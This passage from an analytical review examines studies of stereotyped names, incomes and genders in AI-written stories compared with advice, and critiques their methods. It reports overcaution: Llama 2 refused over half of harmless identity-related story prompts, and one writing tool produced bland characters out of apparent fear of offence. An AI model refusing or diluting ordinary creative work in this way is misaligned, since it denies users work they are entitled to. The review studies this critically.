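Some genres may make models more formulaic than others, though the evidence for this is weaker. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, used Gemini 3 Flash as a writing partner for folktales, poems, children's books and novels. They found "anchoring", which they define as relying too heavily on earlier framing or conventions, in 83% of the folktale sessions and 42% of all sessions. They suggest that the conventions of folktales in the training data may steer the model.

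Those percentages are five of six folktale sessions and ten of 24 sessions overall. By chance alone, folktales would account for at least five of the ten about 3% of the time, and the researchers compared five kinds of behaviour across four genres, so one result like this isn't very surprising. They also tested for anchoring by interrupting with "Stop. Let's do something completely different", so a model could fail by sticking to its previous idea even if that idea was original. The study didn't measure identities, so it is at most a hint that folktales have a stronger pull than novels.

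### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers kept the genre the same and varied the nationality. They sent GPT-4o-mini prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential American story" and collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in total.

In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small hometown. The town has a problem, such as people leaving or a developer wanting to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event that brings everyone together, and decides to stay. The titles of 23 of the 50 American stories begin with "The Last Train".

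The Norwegian stories have much the same plot, with fjords and a forest spirit. The protagonist is usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, and 20 of the 50 stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". In a story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of their smartphones, so the protagonist organises a festival. Almost every Palestinian story has an olive tree.

The nationality seems to supply the names and scenery but not the plot, which isn't typically Norwegian. As Rettberg and Wigers point out, the hero of the best-known Norwegian folktales leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom through cunning, and never thinks of going back. The plot is closer to that of Hallmark's American television films. In a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of them, which Rettberg and Wigers cite, 40% had a protagonist who returned to the small town where she grew up.

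The mixture account would explain this if the word "story" gave most of the weight to American commercial fiction, and words such as "Norwegian" shifted it only a little. A character from Norway would then have a Norwegian name but live an American life. This is speculation, because the model's training data is secret. Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether the shared plot came from their prompt or reflects how models learn narrative structure. They also think deliberate filtering and later training are probably part of the reason the Israeli and Palestinian stories are mild.

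When the researchers dropped the word "potential" from the prompt, the model usually wrote in the language of the country concerned. This change of language is a very clear sign that a single word can shift a model towards different source text, although "potential" has nothing to do with genre.

The claim that the stories share a single plot also depends on judgement. Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for four nationalities closely and sampled many others, but they did not count plots across all 11,800. They asked only for stories, so they can't say whether Norwegian biographies or news reports would have featured returning daughters as often.

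### Elias Thorne and Marcus Chen

Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, repeats the popular observations that chatbots often put a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne in their fiction and that ChatGPT often names a fictional software developer Marcus Chen. If models reuse the same names for the same roles, and those names suggest an ethnicity, then a writing task can introduce an ethnic identity even when the prompt mentions none.

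The best count of the name "Marcus Chen" comes from Claude rather than ChatGPT. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 times to name a software developer in a novel, and it answered "Marcus Chen" every time. Other roles produced more varied names, though every woman living in York was called Eleanor. The plumbers had names such as Mario Castellano and Frank Kowalski, and none was called Chen. These counts estimate P(identity | role), and the link between software developers and a Chinese surname was as strong as this test could show.

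The pattern doesn't extend to all technical experts, however. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave models 30 prompts that each asked for one fictional expert, usually a scientist, and another 30 that each asked for two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used "Marcus Chen" for a lone expert, but used it in 10% of its answers about pairs. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 used the name in 30% of its answers about pairs, most often beside "Elena Vasquez". Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't use it in response to either set of prompts. Brzozowski and Chung take the decline as evidence that the developer suppressed the names, but the counts don't show whether anyone did so on purpose.

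The full name "Elias Thorne" comes from informal tests. The software engineer Daniel May noticed the name and tried "tell me a story" on a few chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026). The primary study, Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), counts only the first name. It uses 20,000 stories that four models wrote from very short prompts such as "Write a story". "Elias" appears in 26.5% of them, compared with 0.02% of the 272,600 human stories from Reddit. More than half of the model-written stories contain a lighthouse.

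The most common name depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used it only nine times. GPT-5.4 Mini used "Mara" most often, and OLMo used "Elara" most often.

OLMo is the most useful of the four because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. Hamilton and Mimno could therefore search that data for the names, and they found that the names weren't common in it. "Elara" appears about 6,600 times per million words in OLMo's own stories, compared with 108 in the stories from its post-training data and 1.2 in the fiction from its pretraining data. Hamilton and Mimno also chose 11 words that are typical of the generated stories, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". Only about 4% of the post-training stories contain any of them.

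If a request for a story produced a fair sample of the fiction a model has seen, these names would be rare. The simplest version of the mixture account is therefore wrong, at least for names. A modified version could still be right if "Write a story" gives nearly all the weight to a small group of texts where Elara is a common name. Hamilton and Mimno found that the typical words were more frequent in the data from the later stages of post-training, which suggests that a small amount of text can have a large influence. But the modified version is hard to test if its supporters can always appeal to an undiscovered source. A better approach would be to remove the suspected stories from the training data, train the model again and see whether Elara disappears.

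The names may soon become common in training data anyway. On Zenodo, an open repository for research, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records presented as papers from journals that don't exist. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 records. Brzozowski told Maiberg that text with such names is now feeding back into models trained on the internet. A future model could then associate research papers with Elena Vasquez because the name really was common in its training text.

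### How sampling sharpens a tendency

A preference can also grow at the moment of writing, because a setting called temperature changes the weights of the options for the next piece of text before the model draws one. If an option has probability p and the temperature is T, its new probability is

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum gives "he" 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 69%. At 0.2, the formula raises each probability to the fifth power, and "he" gets about 88%, although the model itself hasn't changed.

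Temperature can also change the apparent size of a genre effect. Suppose "he" has a probability of 60% in one genre and 52% in another.

| Temperature | "He" in genre 1 | "He" in genre 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

Lowering the temperature can also shrink the difference. If the probabilities were 90% and 80%, both would be above 99% at a temperature of 0.2. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about a genre effect just because they used different temperatures.

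This arithmetic is exact only when the identity depends on a single choice, such as one pronoun. A longer name involves several choices in a row, and a low temperature makes the likeliest option even more likely at each one. But low temperature can't explain all the repeated names. Brzozowski and Chung ran Claude at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, and Claude Sonnet 4 still named Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers about a lone expert.

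## How later training changes where stereotypes appear

A model learns associations in pretraining, and post-training then discourages openly prejudiced answers. Genre effects may arise because post-training leaves the associations in place but limits the tasks in which they appear. For example, a model might still connect the name José with a low income and use that connection in a story but not in financial advice.

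The hypothesis is about a change, so tests of finished models can't settle it. Suppose a finished model gives characters from two groups very different incomes in stories, a gap of 28 points on some scale, but treats the groups almost equally in advice, with a gap of 3 points. At least two histories could lead to this result (the numbers are invented):

| | Gap in stories | Gap in advice |
|---|---|---|
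| Before post-training, if post-training restrained the advice | 30 | 25 |
| Before post-training, if the advice was always fairly equal | 30 | 3 |
| After post-training, in both cases | 28 | 3 |

The difference between the tasks grows from 5 points to 25 in one history and shrinks slightly, from 27 to 25, in the other. Researchers would need to test the same model before and after post-training to distinguish the two histories, but almost all of the evidence comes from finished models. That evidence can still show whether associations survive post-training and whether they are weaker in the tasks where developers would most want to suppress them.

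### The same names in fiction and in advice

The informal test with José and Wei fits the hypothesis well. The tester used GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in 2026, and first asked for fictional characters in various occupations. Surgeons, chief executives and engineers were usually men, nurses and teachers were usually women, and top students tended to be Asian. Stories written from a name alone gave José an income of about $42,000 a year and Wei about $111,000. Users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha all got budgets of $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year, which is less than half of Wei's fictional income.

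To check whether the models had inferred anything about users' incomes, the tester invented two users who revealed their social class over several messages. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the Aspen user and $145,000 to the other, a difference of about 2%. When asked to estimate their current incomes, it gave $800,000 to $1 million for the Aspen user and about $85,000 for the other, roughly a tenfold difference. Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income, but named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

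Requests about taste produced larger differences. Cheerful requests for a book, with an emoji and two exclamation marks, more often led to romance and romantic comedies, while blunt ones more often led to science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness for users who wrote in a feminine style, and adventure, surfing and nightlife for those who wrote in a masculine style. The tester guesses that post-training stops models from using identity where it would look like discrimination but allows it where it could pass as personalisation.

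That guess is plausible, but the test is too small and uncontrolled to establish it. The write-up includes a sample size for only one question, which is about chest symptoms. Users with at least six different names asked it, and none of the 40 answers dismissed the symptoms. If the tester divided the answers evenly among six names, each name had about seven. A model that dismissed a third of the requests from one name would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in seven tries.

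The tasks also differed in more than genre. The tester told the models to use their first idea for the fictional characters, which probably encouraged stereotypes. The budget requests signalled identity through a name, while the book requests used a writing style, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that the type of cue can matter more than the group. An emoji may also signal mood more than gender, and someone who writes cheerfully might well prefer a romantic comedy to a thriller.

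The income estimates are also hard to interpret. Gemini gave them only after the salary advice, so it may not have inferred the users' incomes until the tester asked. In that case, it wasn't withholding an inference when it gave the advice.

### What "Redirected, Not Removed" measured

A much larger study, *Redirected, Not Removed*, reaches a similar conclusion. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on seven tasks with about 45,000 prompts, covering nine kinds of identity, including gender, race, caste and accent. (The lead author is Divyanshu Kumar, not the Abhishek Kumar of the haiku experiment.) All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing that ordinary bias tests miss problems. That interest is a reason to check the numbers, and the paper's tables are detailed enough to do so.

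The study uses two main measures:

stereotype score = stereotypical choices ÷ answered prompts

refusal rate = outright refusals ÷ all prompts

Kumar and colleagues treat a stereotype score of 0.5 as neutral. They call a task explicit if a model could easily recognise it as a test of bias, and implicit otherwise. In one explicit task, the model chooses which of two people may sit with the village elders at a feast. In an implicit one, it chooses a caste to fill the blank in a sentence about a "pure and sacred" person.

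In their abstract, Kumar and colleagues write that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones, with differences of up to 0.43 between tasks. However, the largest difference they highlight is in the opposite direction. Among the prompts it answered, GPT-5.4-mini was more stereotypical when choosing between people, an explicit task (1.00), than when completing a sentence, an implicit one (0.574).

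The researchers' explanation is that post-training works through refusals, which the stereotype score leaves out. The score can't show a benefit from refusing, because a refused prompt disappears from the calculation. It is therefore worth calculating how often the model gave a stereotypical answer out of all the prompts:

| GPT-5.4-mini | Choosing between people | Completing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
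| Prompts | 2,478 | 3,767 |
| Refusal rate | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| Stereotype score among answers | 1.00 | 0.574 |
| Stereotypical share of all prompts, if the model answered everything it didn't refuse | 77% | 56% |
| Answers that the researchers scored | 1,227 | 3,695 |
| Stereotypical share of all prompts, using only the scored answers | 50% | 56% |

The explicit task still produced more stereotypes, by about 21 percentage points, if we calculate from the refusal rate, but slightly fewer if we use the number of scored answers. The two calculations disagree because refusals account for only about 567 of the 1,251 choices without a score, leaving 684 unexplained. Some of these may be replies that were off-topic or merely repeated the prompt, which the researchers also exclude. But even the calculation that favours their explanation gives a difference of only 7 points, much less than the headline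 figure of 43.

The other scores don't show a simple divide between explicit and implicit tasks either.

| Task | Type | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok-4.1 (non-reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | Explicit | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | Explicit | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Write a short comparison of two people | Semi-explicit | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
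| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Fill in a blank | Implicit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Assign two people to two jobs | Implicit | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.4-mini's score of 0.07 for assigning jobs is especially hard to reconcile with the headline claim. The prompt told the model to follow "common societal perceptions", but when it answered, it nearly always gave the higher-status job to the person from the marginalised group. Four of the seven models averaged higher scores on explicit tasks than on implicit ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the hypothesis better, averaging 0.53 on explicit tasks and 0.62 on implicit ones, but those averages combine very different scores.

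The scores also aren't on a common scale. In the continuation task, the model chooses between a stereotyped option, a neutral one and an irrelevant one, so random choices would score about 0.33, not 0.5. The sentence completion score is the share of completions that contain a stereotype, which has no obvious neutral value. A model that scores 0.57 on one task and 0.25 on another isn't necessarily more biased on the first, and the 0.32 difference doesn't measure how much its bias varies between them.

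The way a model has to answer seems to matter as much as whether the task is explicit. Choosing between people and filling in a blank are at opposite ends of the researchers' scale, but every model scored at least 0.91 on both. Both tasks force a choice between named groups with no neutral option. Feng and colleagues likewise found stronger gender stereotypes when models had to pick a word from a list than when they wrote stories. Forced choice doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because models also had to choose when asked which sentence was more plausible, and scores for that task ranged from 0.16 to 0.82.

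Kumar and colleagues support their explanation by contrasting the models that refuse more with Grok-4.1, which they describe as less aligned and about equally biased on every task. Grok scored above 0.7 on most tasks, but its two versions scored only 0.26 and 0.33 on story continuations. Grok also differs from the other models in its pretraining data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. The study provides strong evidence that a model's apparent bias depends on the test, but much weaker evidence that post-training is the reason. It also doesn't compare recognised genres, such as stories and reference letters, in any of its seven tasks.

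### Associations that survive post-training

The evidence is better for the more modest claim that post-training leaves many associations intact. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to identify the right person, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then had eight models put one of two group labels next to each word in a list. On average, the models showed stereotypical associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

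In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words in a list and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. The test adds the share of pleasant words and the share of unpleasant words paired stereotypically, then subtracts 1, so the score was 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum. A model that paired words without regard to the stereotype would score about zero. For school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities to girls, scoring 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

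The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Lee and Lai tested somewhat newer ones in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. They measured how much text a reasoning model writes before it answers, counted in small pieces called tokens. A reasoning model usually writes more when a problem is harder.

Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. People tend to be slower when the sorting rule conflicts with a familiar association. In their version, a prompt might tell the model to classify men under "career" and women under "family", and then ask where "Steve" belongs. Another prompt reverses the rule. The correct answer is always in the instructions, and they compared how many reasoning tokens the model used under each rule. They ran ten such tests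 on five models, sending each model 12,920 requests.

In the September 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53% more tokens on average when the rule conflicted with the association, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight tests, and two open models mostly followed the same pattern. In all the tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

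In *When AI Hesitates*, a November interview, Lai (2026) summarises the result by saying that reasoning models take longer over information that defies stereotypes, "just like humans". That fits four of the five models, but Claude used fewer tokens when the rule conflicted with the stereotype. Lee and Lai suggest that safety training explains this reversal. Claude's reasoning discussed whether the task was about bias far more than the other models' reasoning did, and often named the Implicit Association Test. But it named the test more often when the rule conflicted with the stereotype, so recognising the test doesn't explain the reversal in any simple way.

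All five models also used more tokens when they had to classify flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant, so extra tokens don't necessarily indicate prejudice. The test seems to detect any conflict between an instruction and a familiar association, social or not. What the original test measures in people is also disputed. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used...*, reports on an analysis of about 109,000 sessions that suggests the scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice.

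Still, the study is useful evidence about post-training because it shows that a model can follow an instruction to put Steve under "family", so that its answers look unbiased, while the association still affects how it reaches them. Lee and Lai didn't test creative writing, so it isn't known whether the same association would influence a story by that model.

### Refusals

Refusal is the most visible way post-training can restrict a stereotype to certain tasks. In Bai and colleagues' study, models refused to make about 20% of the decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop, but refused none of the word-association prompts. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but the models still made the other 80% of the decisions, and those were biased on average.

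Models have sometimes refused creative writing tasks too. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, asked Llama 2 to write stories and other short texts on harmless topics such as shopping. It fully or partly refused 55.4% of the prompts that mentioned an identity, but only 3.9% of those about "someone" or "a person". The rate was 9.8% for "a man" and 92.2% for "a white Christian". A study of stereotypes in Llama 2's stories would therefore have had very few stories about some groups, and those might not have been typical of what the model would have written without refusals.

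Devinney and colleagues argue that such refusals are harmful in themselves because they present ordinary identities as dangerous or inappropriate topics. A user who asks for a story about someone like themselves is lectured instead of getting the story. Newer models seem much less likely to refuse to write about identity. All 23 models in *StereoTales* produced stories about characters with a specified religion, gender or origin, so the range of restricted tasks has probably changed since 2024.

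Refusals can depend on a prompt's content as well as on the task. In the fill-in-the-blank task of *Redirected, Not Removed*, models refused 8.7% of the caste prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", and 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. This comparison is more convincing than the one between explicit and implicit tasks because both sets of prompts have the same format. It suggests that post-training does more to prevent insults than flattering stereotypes. The practical effect is modest, however, because the models didn't refuse most of the negative prompts.

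A high refusal rate is not good evidence of low bias, because a model may refuse mostly when a task goes against a stereotype. In Lee and Lai's study, 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came when the rule matched it. Nearly all of the refusals were in the tests about race. If o3-mini behaved similarly in fiction, its refusals would make characters who go against the stereotype rarer and could strengthen it.

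### Do advice questions simply have narrower answers?

A model could give equal advice and unequal stories even if it had not been specifically trained to avoid stereotypes in advice. Most reasonable answers to a question about the salary for a particular job fall within a fairly narrow range, and the applicant's childhood has little bearing on them. In fiction, the model has to invent such details. If a story prompt contains only the name Wei, the model has almost nothing else on which to base the character's income, so even a weak association with the name can make a large difference.

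The same problem affects comparisons between standard bias tests and stories. Le Jeune and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, the question-answering test on which GPT-4 had scored 98%. Yet every model in their study, including Claude Opus 4.6, produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations in its stories. Developers may have trained their models to pass tests like BBQ and neglected fiction, but the tasks also differ. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is that there isn't enough information, while a story about a job interview can hardly avoid saying what the job is. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" whenever it should could therefore still write stereotyped stories.

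Narrow answers probably don't fully explain the results for advice. Before testing the commercial models, the researcher who tested José and Wei experimented with three small open models. Changing their internal activity to represent a user of higher social class raised their salary recommendations by 141%, so salary advice can vary a great deal. But this method, called steering, can affect a model much more strongly than a mention of Aspen would, and small open models differ from commercial ones in many ways besides post-training.

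A model could also reason more for some tasks than for others. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can show less bias on some word-association tests when it reasons before answering. If a model reasons at length about a budget but starts a story immediately, the story could be more stereotyped as a result, even if post-training included no rule about either genre.

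A better experiment would hold the question fixed and change only the genre. A researcher could ask what salary Wei or José should request for a job, and also ask for a scene in which a careers adviser answers the same question. If the figures for Wei and José were equal in both genres, the narrowness of the question would plausibly explain the equal advice. If they differed only in the scene, the genre would matter even for a narrow question. Running the experiment on an open model before and after post-training would show whether post-training had created the difference. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher would have to write the prompts as the beginnings of documents, such as an advice column and a story.

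### More women in the same order

Some developers may have tried to remove stereotypes from fiction as well as from advice. The most noticeable result is a large share of female characters. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models each write 75 story openings about people in each of 106 occupations. Women were usually between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, and men did in five.

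The occupations nevertheless stayed in a familiar order. The researchers ranked them from most female to most male for each model, then compared each ranking with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over the ten models was about 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the employment figures. The ratings were the closer match for every model, perhaps partly because the employment figures combine jobs such as "writer" and "author" that have separate ratings.

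A general push toward female characters would make women more common without removing the stereotype. Suppose that before the push, 20% of a model's engineers and 90% of its nurses are women. The odds of a woman are then 1 to 4 for engineers and 9 to 1 for nurses. If post-training multiplies both odds by six, they become 6 to 4 and 54 to 1, so 60% of the engineers and 98% of the nurses are women. Most engineers are now women, but the share is still higher among nurses. The gap between the two jobs has fallen from 70 points to 38, partly because the share of women among nurses had little room to rise.

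Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the excess of women. In their experiment, GPT-2 XL, an older model without this kind of post-training, made 82% of its main characters men. This fits their explanation but is not a controlled test, since GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text. Even if post-training is responsible, developers might not have intended the result. Raters could have preferred stories about women for reasons unrelated to fairness, and rewarding those stories would have made women more common.

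Whether this counts as overcorrection depends on the baseline. Compared with US employment, the models wrote about too few men. But a writer might reasonably want more female engineers in fiction than there are in real life. Making nearly every nurse a woman is harder to defend, because it adds to an existing stereotype.

### Asking a model to avoid stereotypes

Users and developers can also try to change stories through the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues compared their usual instructions with two alternatives, one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and one that prohibited stereotypical depictions. The prohibition tended to reduce harmful associations, while the request for diversity made little difference.

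This may be because a request for diversity changes which characters appear but not what their lives are like. If the prompt specifies a Jewish main character, a more varied cast won't stop the model from giving that character a job in finance, but an instruction to avoid stereotypes might.

The prohibition reduced the total number of associations as well as the harmful ones, which could be a drawback. Researchers have fewer attributes to connect when a story has less detail about its main character. The count of harmful associations could therefore fall because the characters were vaguer, even if the remaining details were just as stereotyped.

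*Fabula* (2026) describes the development of an AI writing tool with help from professional writers, who found both Western stereotypes and excessive caution in its scripts. One writer wanted a "sassy" older woman like the Central Asian women she knew, but the model kept making the character bland. When she asked for a Muslim character, the model supplied a generic Muslim name and added nothing else to the story. She attributed this to a fear of offending people. These are one writer's experiences with one tool, but they illustrate why counting stereotypes is an incomplete measure of success, since a model could avoid them entirely by writing characters with no particular background.

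A more specific instruction might avoid some of this blandness. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) has a model explain the pattern of genders and ethnicities in a batch of its stories, then adds that explanation to the prompt for the next batch. The model would then have a particular imbalance to correct, such as too many male engineers, instead of a general warning about stereotypes. To be useful, the explanation only has to describe the pattern correctly, not identify its cause. But a correction based on who appears in the stories could easily repeat the result of *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, with a more balanced cast whose members still have stereotypical lives.

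## Experiments that keep the identities and change the task

Developers have often reported a score on one standard test as a measure of how biased a model is. Google and Anthropic, for example, both described better scores on BBQ as a reduction in bias. Anyone who chooses a model on that basis assumes that the least biased model on the test will also be the least biased at writing bedtime stories or career advice. Several studies have tested this assumption by giving models more than one task about the same groups. They found little support for it, although some of the comparisons are weaker than they look.

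### A short test and three kinds of writing

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a short test of gender and occupation with three kinds of writing that people actually request: bedtime stories, exercises for English learners, and user personas (sketches of imaginary customers that designers use to plan a product). Every task covered the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

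In the short test, the model receives a phrase such as "accountant is". The researchers add up the probabilities it gives to male next words ("he", "his", "male") and to female ones, then scale the two totals so that they sum to 1. For the longer tasks, they had each model write at least 30 texts per occupation and counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. Both methods give a male share and a female share for each occupation, so the same three scores work for both:

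neutrality = average of |male share − female share|

skew = average of (male share − female share)

stereotype = average of (share of the stereotypical gender − share of the other)

The same texts can look biased on one score and not on another. A model that made everyone a woman would score 1 for neutrality, the worst possible result, and −1 for skew. But its stereotype score would be 0, because the two halves of the list would cancel out, as they nearly did for Feng and colleagues.

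The researchers then ranked seven models on the short test and on each kind of writing. They also tested GPT-4 and Mixtral on the writing tasks, but couldn't get the word probabilities required for the short test. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order on two tasks and −1 means they ranked in opposite orders.

| Score | Bedtime stories | Personas | English exercises |
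|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Skew | 0.57 | 0.54 | −0.39 |
| Stereotype | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

The average was 0.12, so the short test predicted the order of the models poorly. The writing tasks didn't predict one another well either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises.

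Lum and colleagues also checked whether choosing the least biased model with the short test would give the same choice as the writing tasks. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the choices matched in three of nine comparisons, the average expected from random guessing. Among all seven models, they matched in none, which would happen about 25% of the time with random guessing. The comparison also treats the lowest score as the least biased even when it is negative, so a model that wrote only about women would rank as the least biased on skew.

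The main weakness is that the experiment covers only seven models, from just two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. Each writing score rests on at least 1,200 texts, which keeps the margin of error on a model's skew below 0.06. But with seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that there is no good evidence that the short test is useful for ranking models, not that the test is useless, which is roughly how Lum and colleagues put it.

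#### Which jobs, rather than which model

The short test did better at predicting which occupations a given model would stereotype. The appendix compares the 40 occupations within each Llama 2 model, averaging over ten wordings of each prompt. The stereotype score's correlation with the short test ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 for personas and from 0.68 to 0.82 for exercises, but it was negative for bedtime stories, ranging from −0.65 to −0.20.

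The negative values don't necessarily mean that the stories reversed the stereotypes, because the correlations for skew were positive in all three tasks (0.33 to 0.66). A general shift toward one gender could produce both results. Suppose the male share minus the female share is +0.8 for carpenters and −0.2 for nurses in the short test, and both values are 0.6 lower in the stories, at +0.2 and −0.8. Carpenters are more male than nurses in both tasks, but the stereotype score is higher for carpenters in the short test (0.8 against 0.2) and for nurses in the stories (0.8 against 0.2).

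Lum and colleagues describe the correlations across occupations as mostly close to zero. Some of these correlations compare a single wording of one task with the average of ten wordings of the other, and they are much lower than the rest. The gap is odd because different wordings of the longer prompts usually gave similar results, according to the same paper. A mistake in lining up the occupations could explain it, so the comparisons that treat both tasks the same way are probably more reliable.

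#### Filling in blanks

A short test can also miss stereotypes because it requires one exact answer. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, collected 710 pairs of identities and traits from a Reddit thread in which people described stereotypes that were true of them, such as a German who is always on time. Six open models filled in the missing half of a pair with an accuracy of at most 0.1. But when the same models wrote short texts about the pairs, the researchers judged the texts generic and stereotyped.

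The low accuracy is weak evidence that the models lacked the associations, since "I am German and I..." has many reasonable endings. But the evidence of stereotyping in the longer texts isn't strong either. It comes from how abstract the wording was, and the wording was about equally abstract whether the prompt paired the German with punctuality or with a randomly chosen trait.

### Real requests under different names

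In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used real prompts instead of invented ones. They took the first messages of about 1.1 million chats from paying ChatGPT users and generated new replies after changing the name that the chatbot had stored for each user. They used only the first message because a different reply could have changed what the user wrote next. A language model had sorted messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a story, debugging code and drafting a legal document. These tasks covered about 30% of all messages.

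In one example from a public collection of chats, the user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects in 48% of its replies to a user named Ashley and 5% of its replies to a user named Anthony. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared.

To score such differences, GPT-4o compared a reply to a woman's name with a reply to a man's, without knowing which was which. It decided whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. The score subtracts accidental stereotypes that point the other way:

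net rate = P(the pair fits a harmful stereotype) − P(the pair fits it in reverse)

In the "ece" example, a pair fits the stereotype when Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering, which has a probability of 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456. The reverse has a probability of 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026. If the rater flags every pair of either kind, the net rate is 0.43, which is also the difference between how often Ashley gets education (48%) and how often Anthony does (5%). With two possible replies, the net rate therefore equals the association between the name and the reply.

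#### Stories had the highest rates

In a random sample of English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models. Story writing had the highest rates of any task. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, more than twenty times its rate over all chats. The other five models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, stayed below 1% on every task.

This fits the idea that tasks with narrow answers leave less room for stereotypes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of genre. Although each request stayed the same when the name changed, the requests for stories and the requests for legal documents were about different topics.

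The differences between GPT-4o mini's stories were small, and a single user would be very unlikely to notice them. When GPT-4o compared two stories on how often they used female pronouns for the main character, it picked the story for the user with a woman's name 52.7% of the time, counting a tie as half. With no difference, the figure would be 50%. The stories for women's names also contained slightly more emotion (52.1%), and those for men's names had a slightly darker tone (51.8%).

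For GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions, but the tasks ranked in nearly the same order. The custom instructions came with a warning that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may have lowered the rates.

#### Checking the rater

GPT-4o was unusable as a rater when the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group. It labeled almost any difference between the replies a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem.

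They then compared its ratings with those of people recruited online. For gender, the correlation was 0.86 across 50 pairs of replies. The correlations for race were lower, at 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The finding about stories concerns gender, for which the ratings were most reliable.

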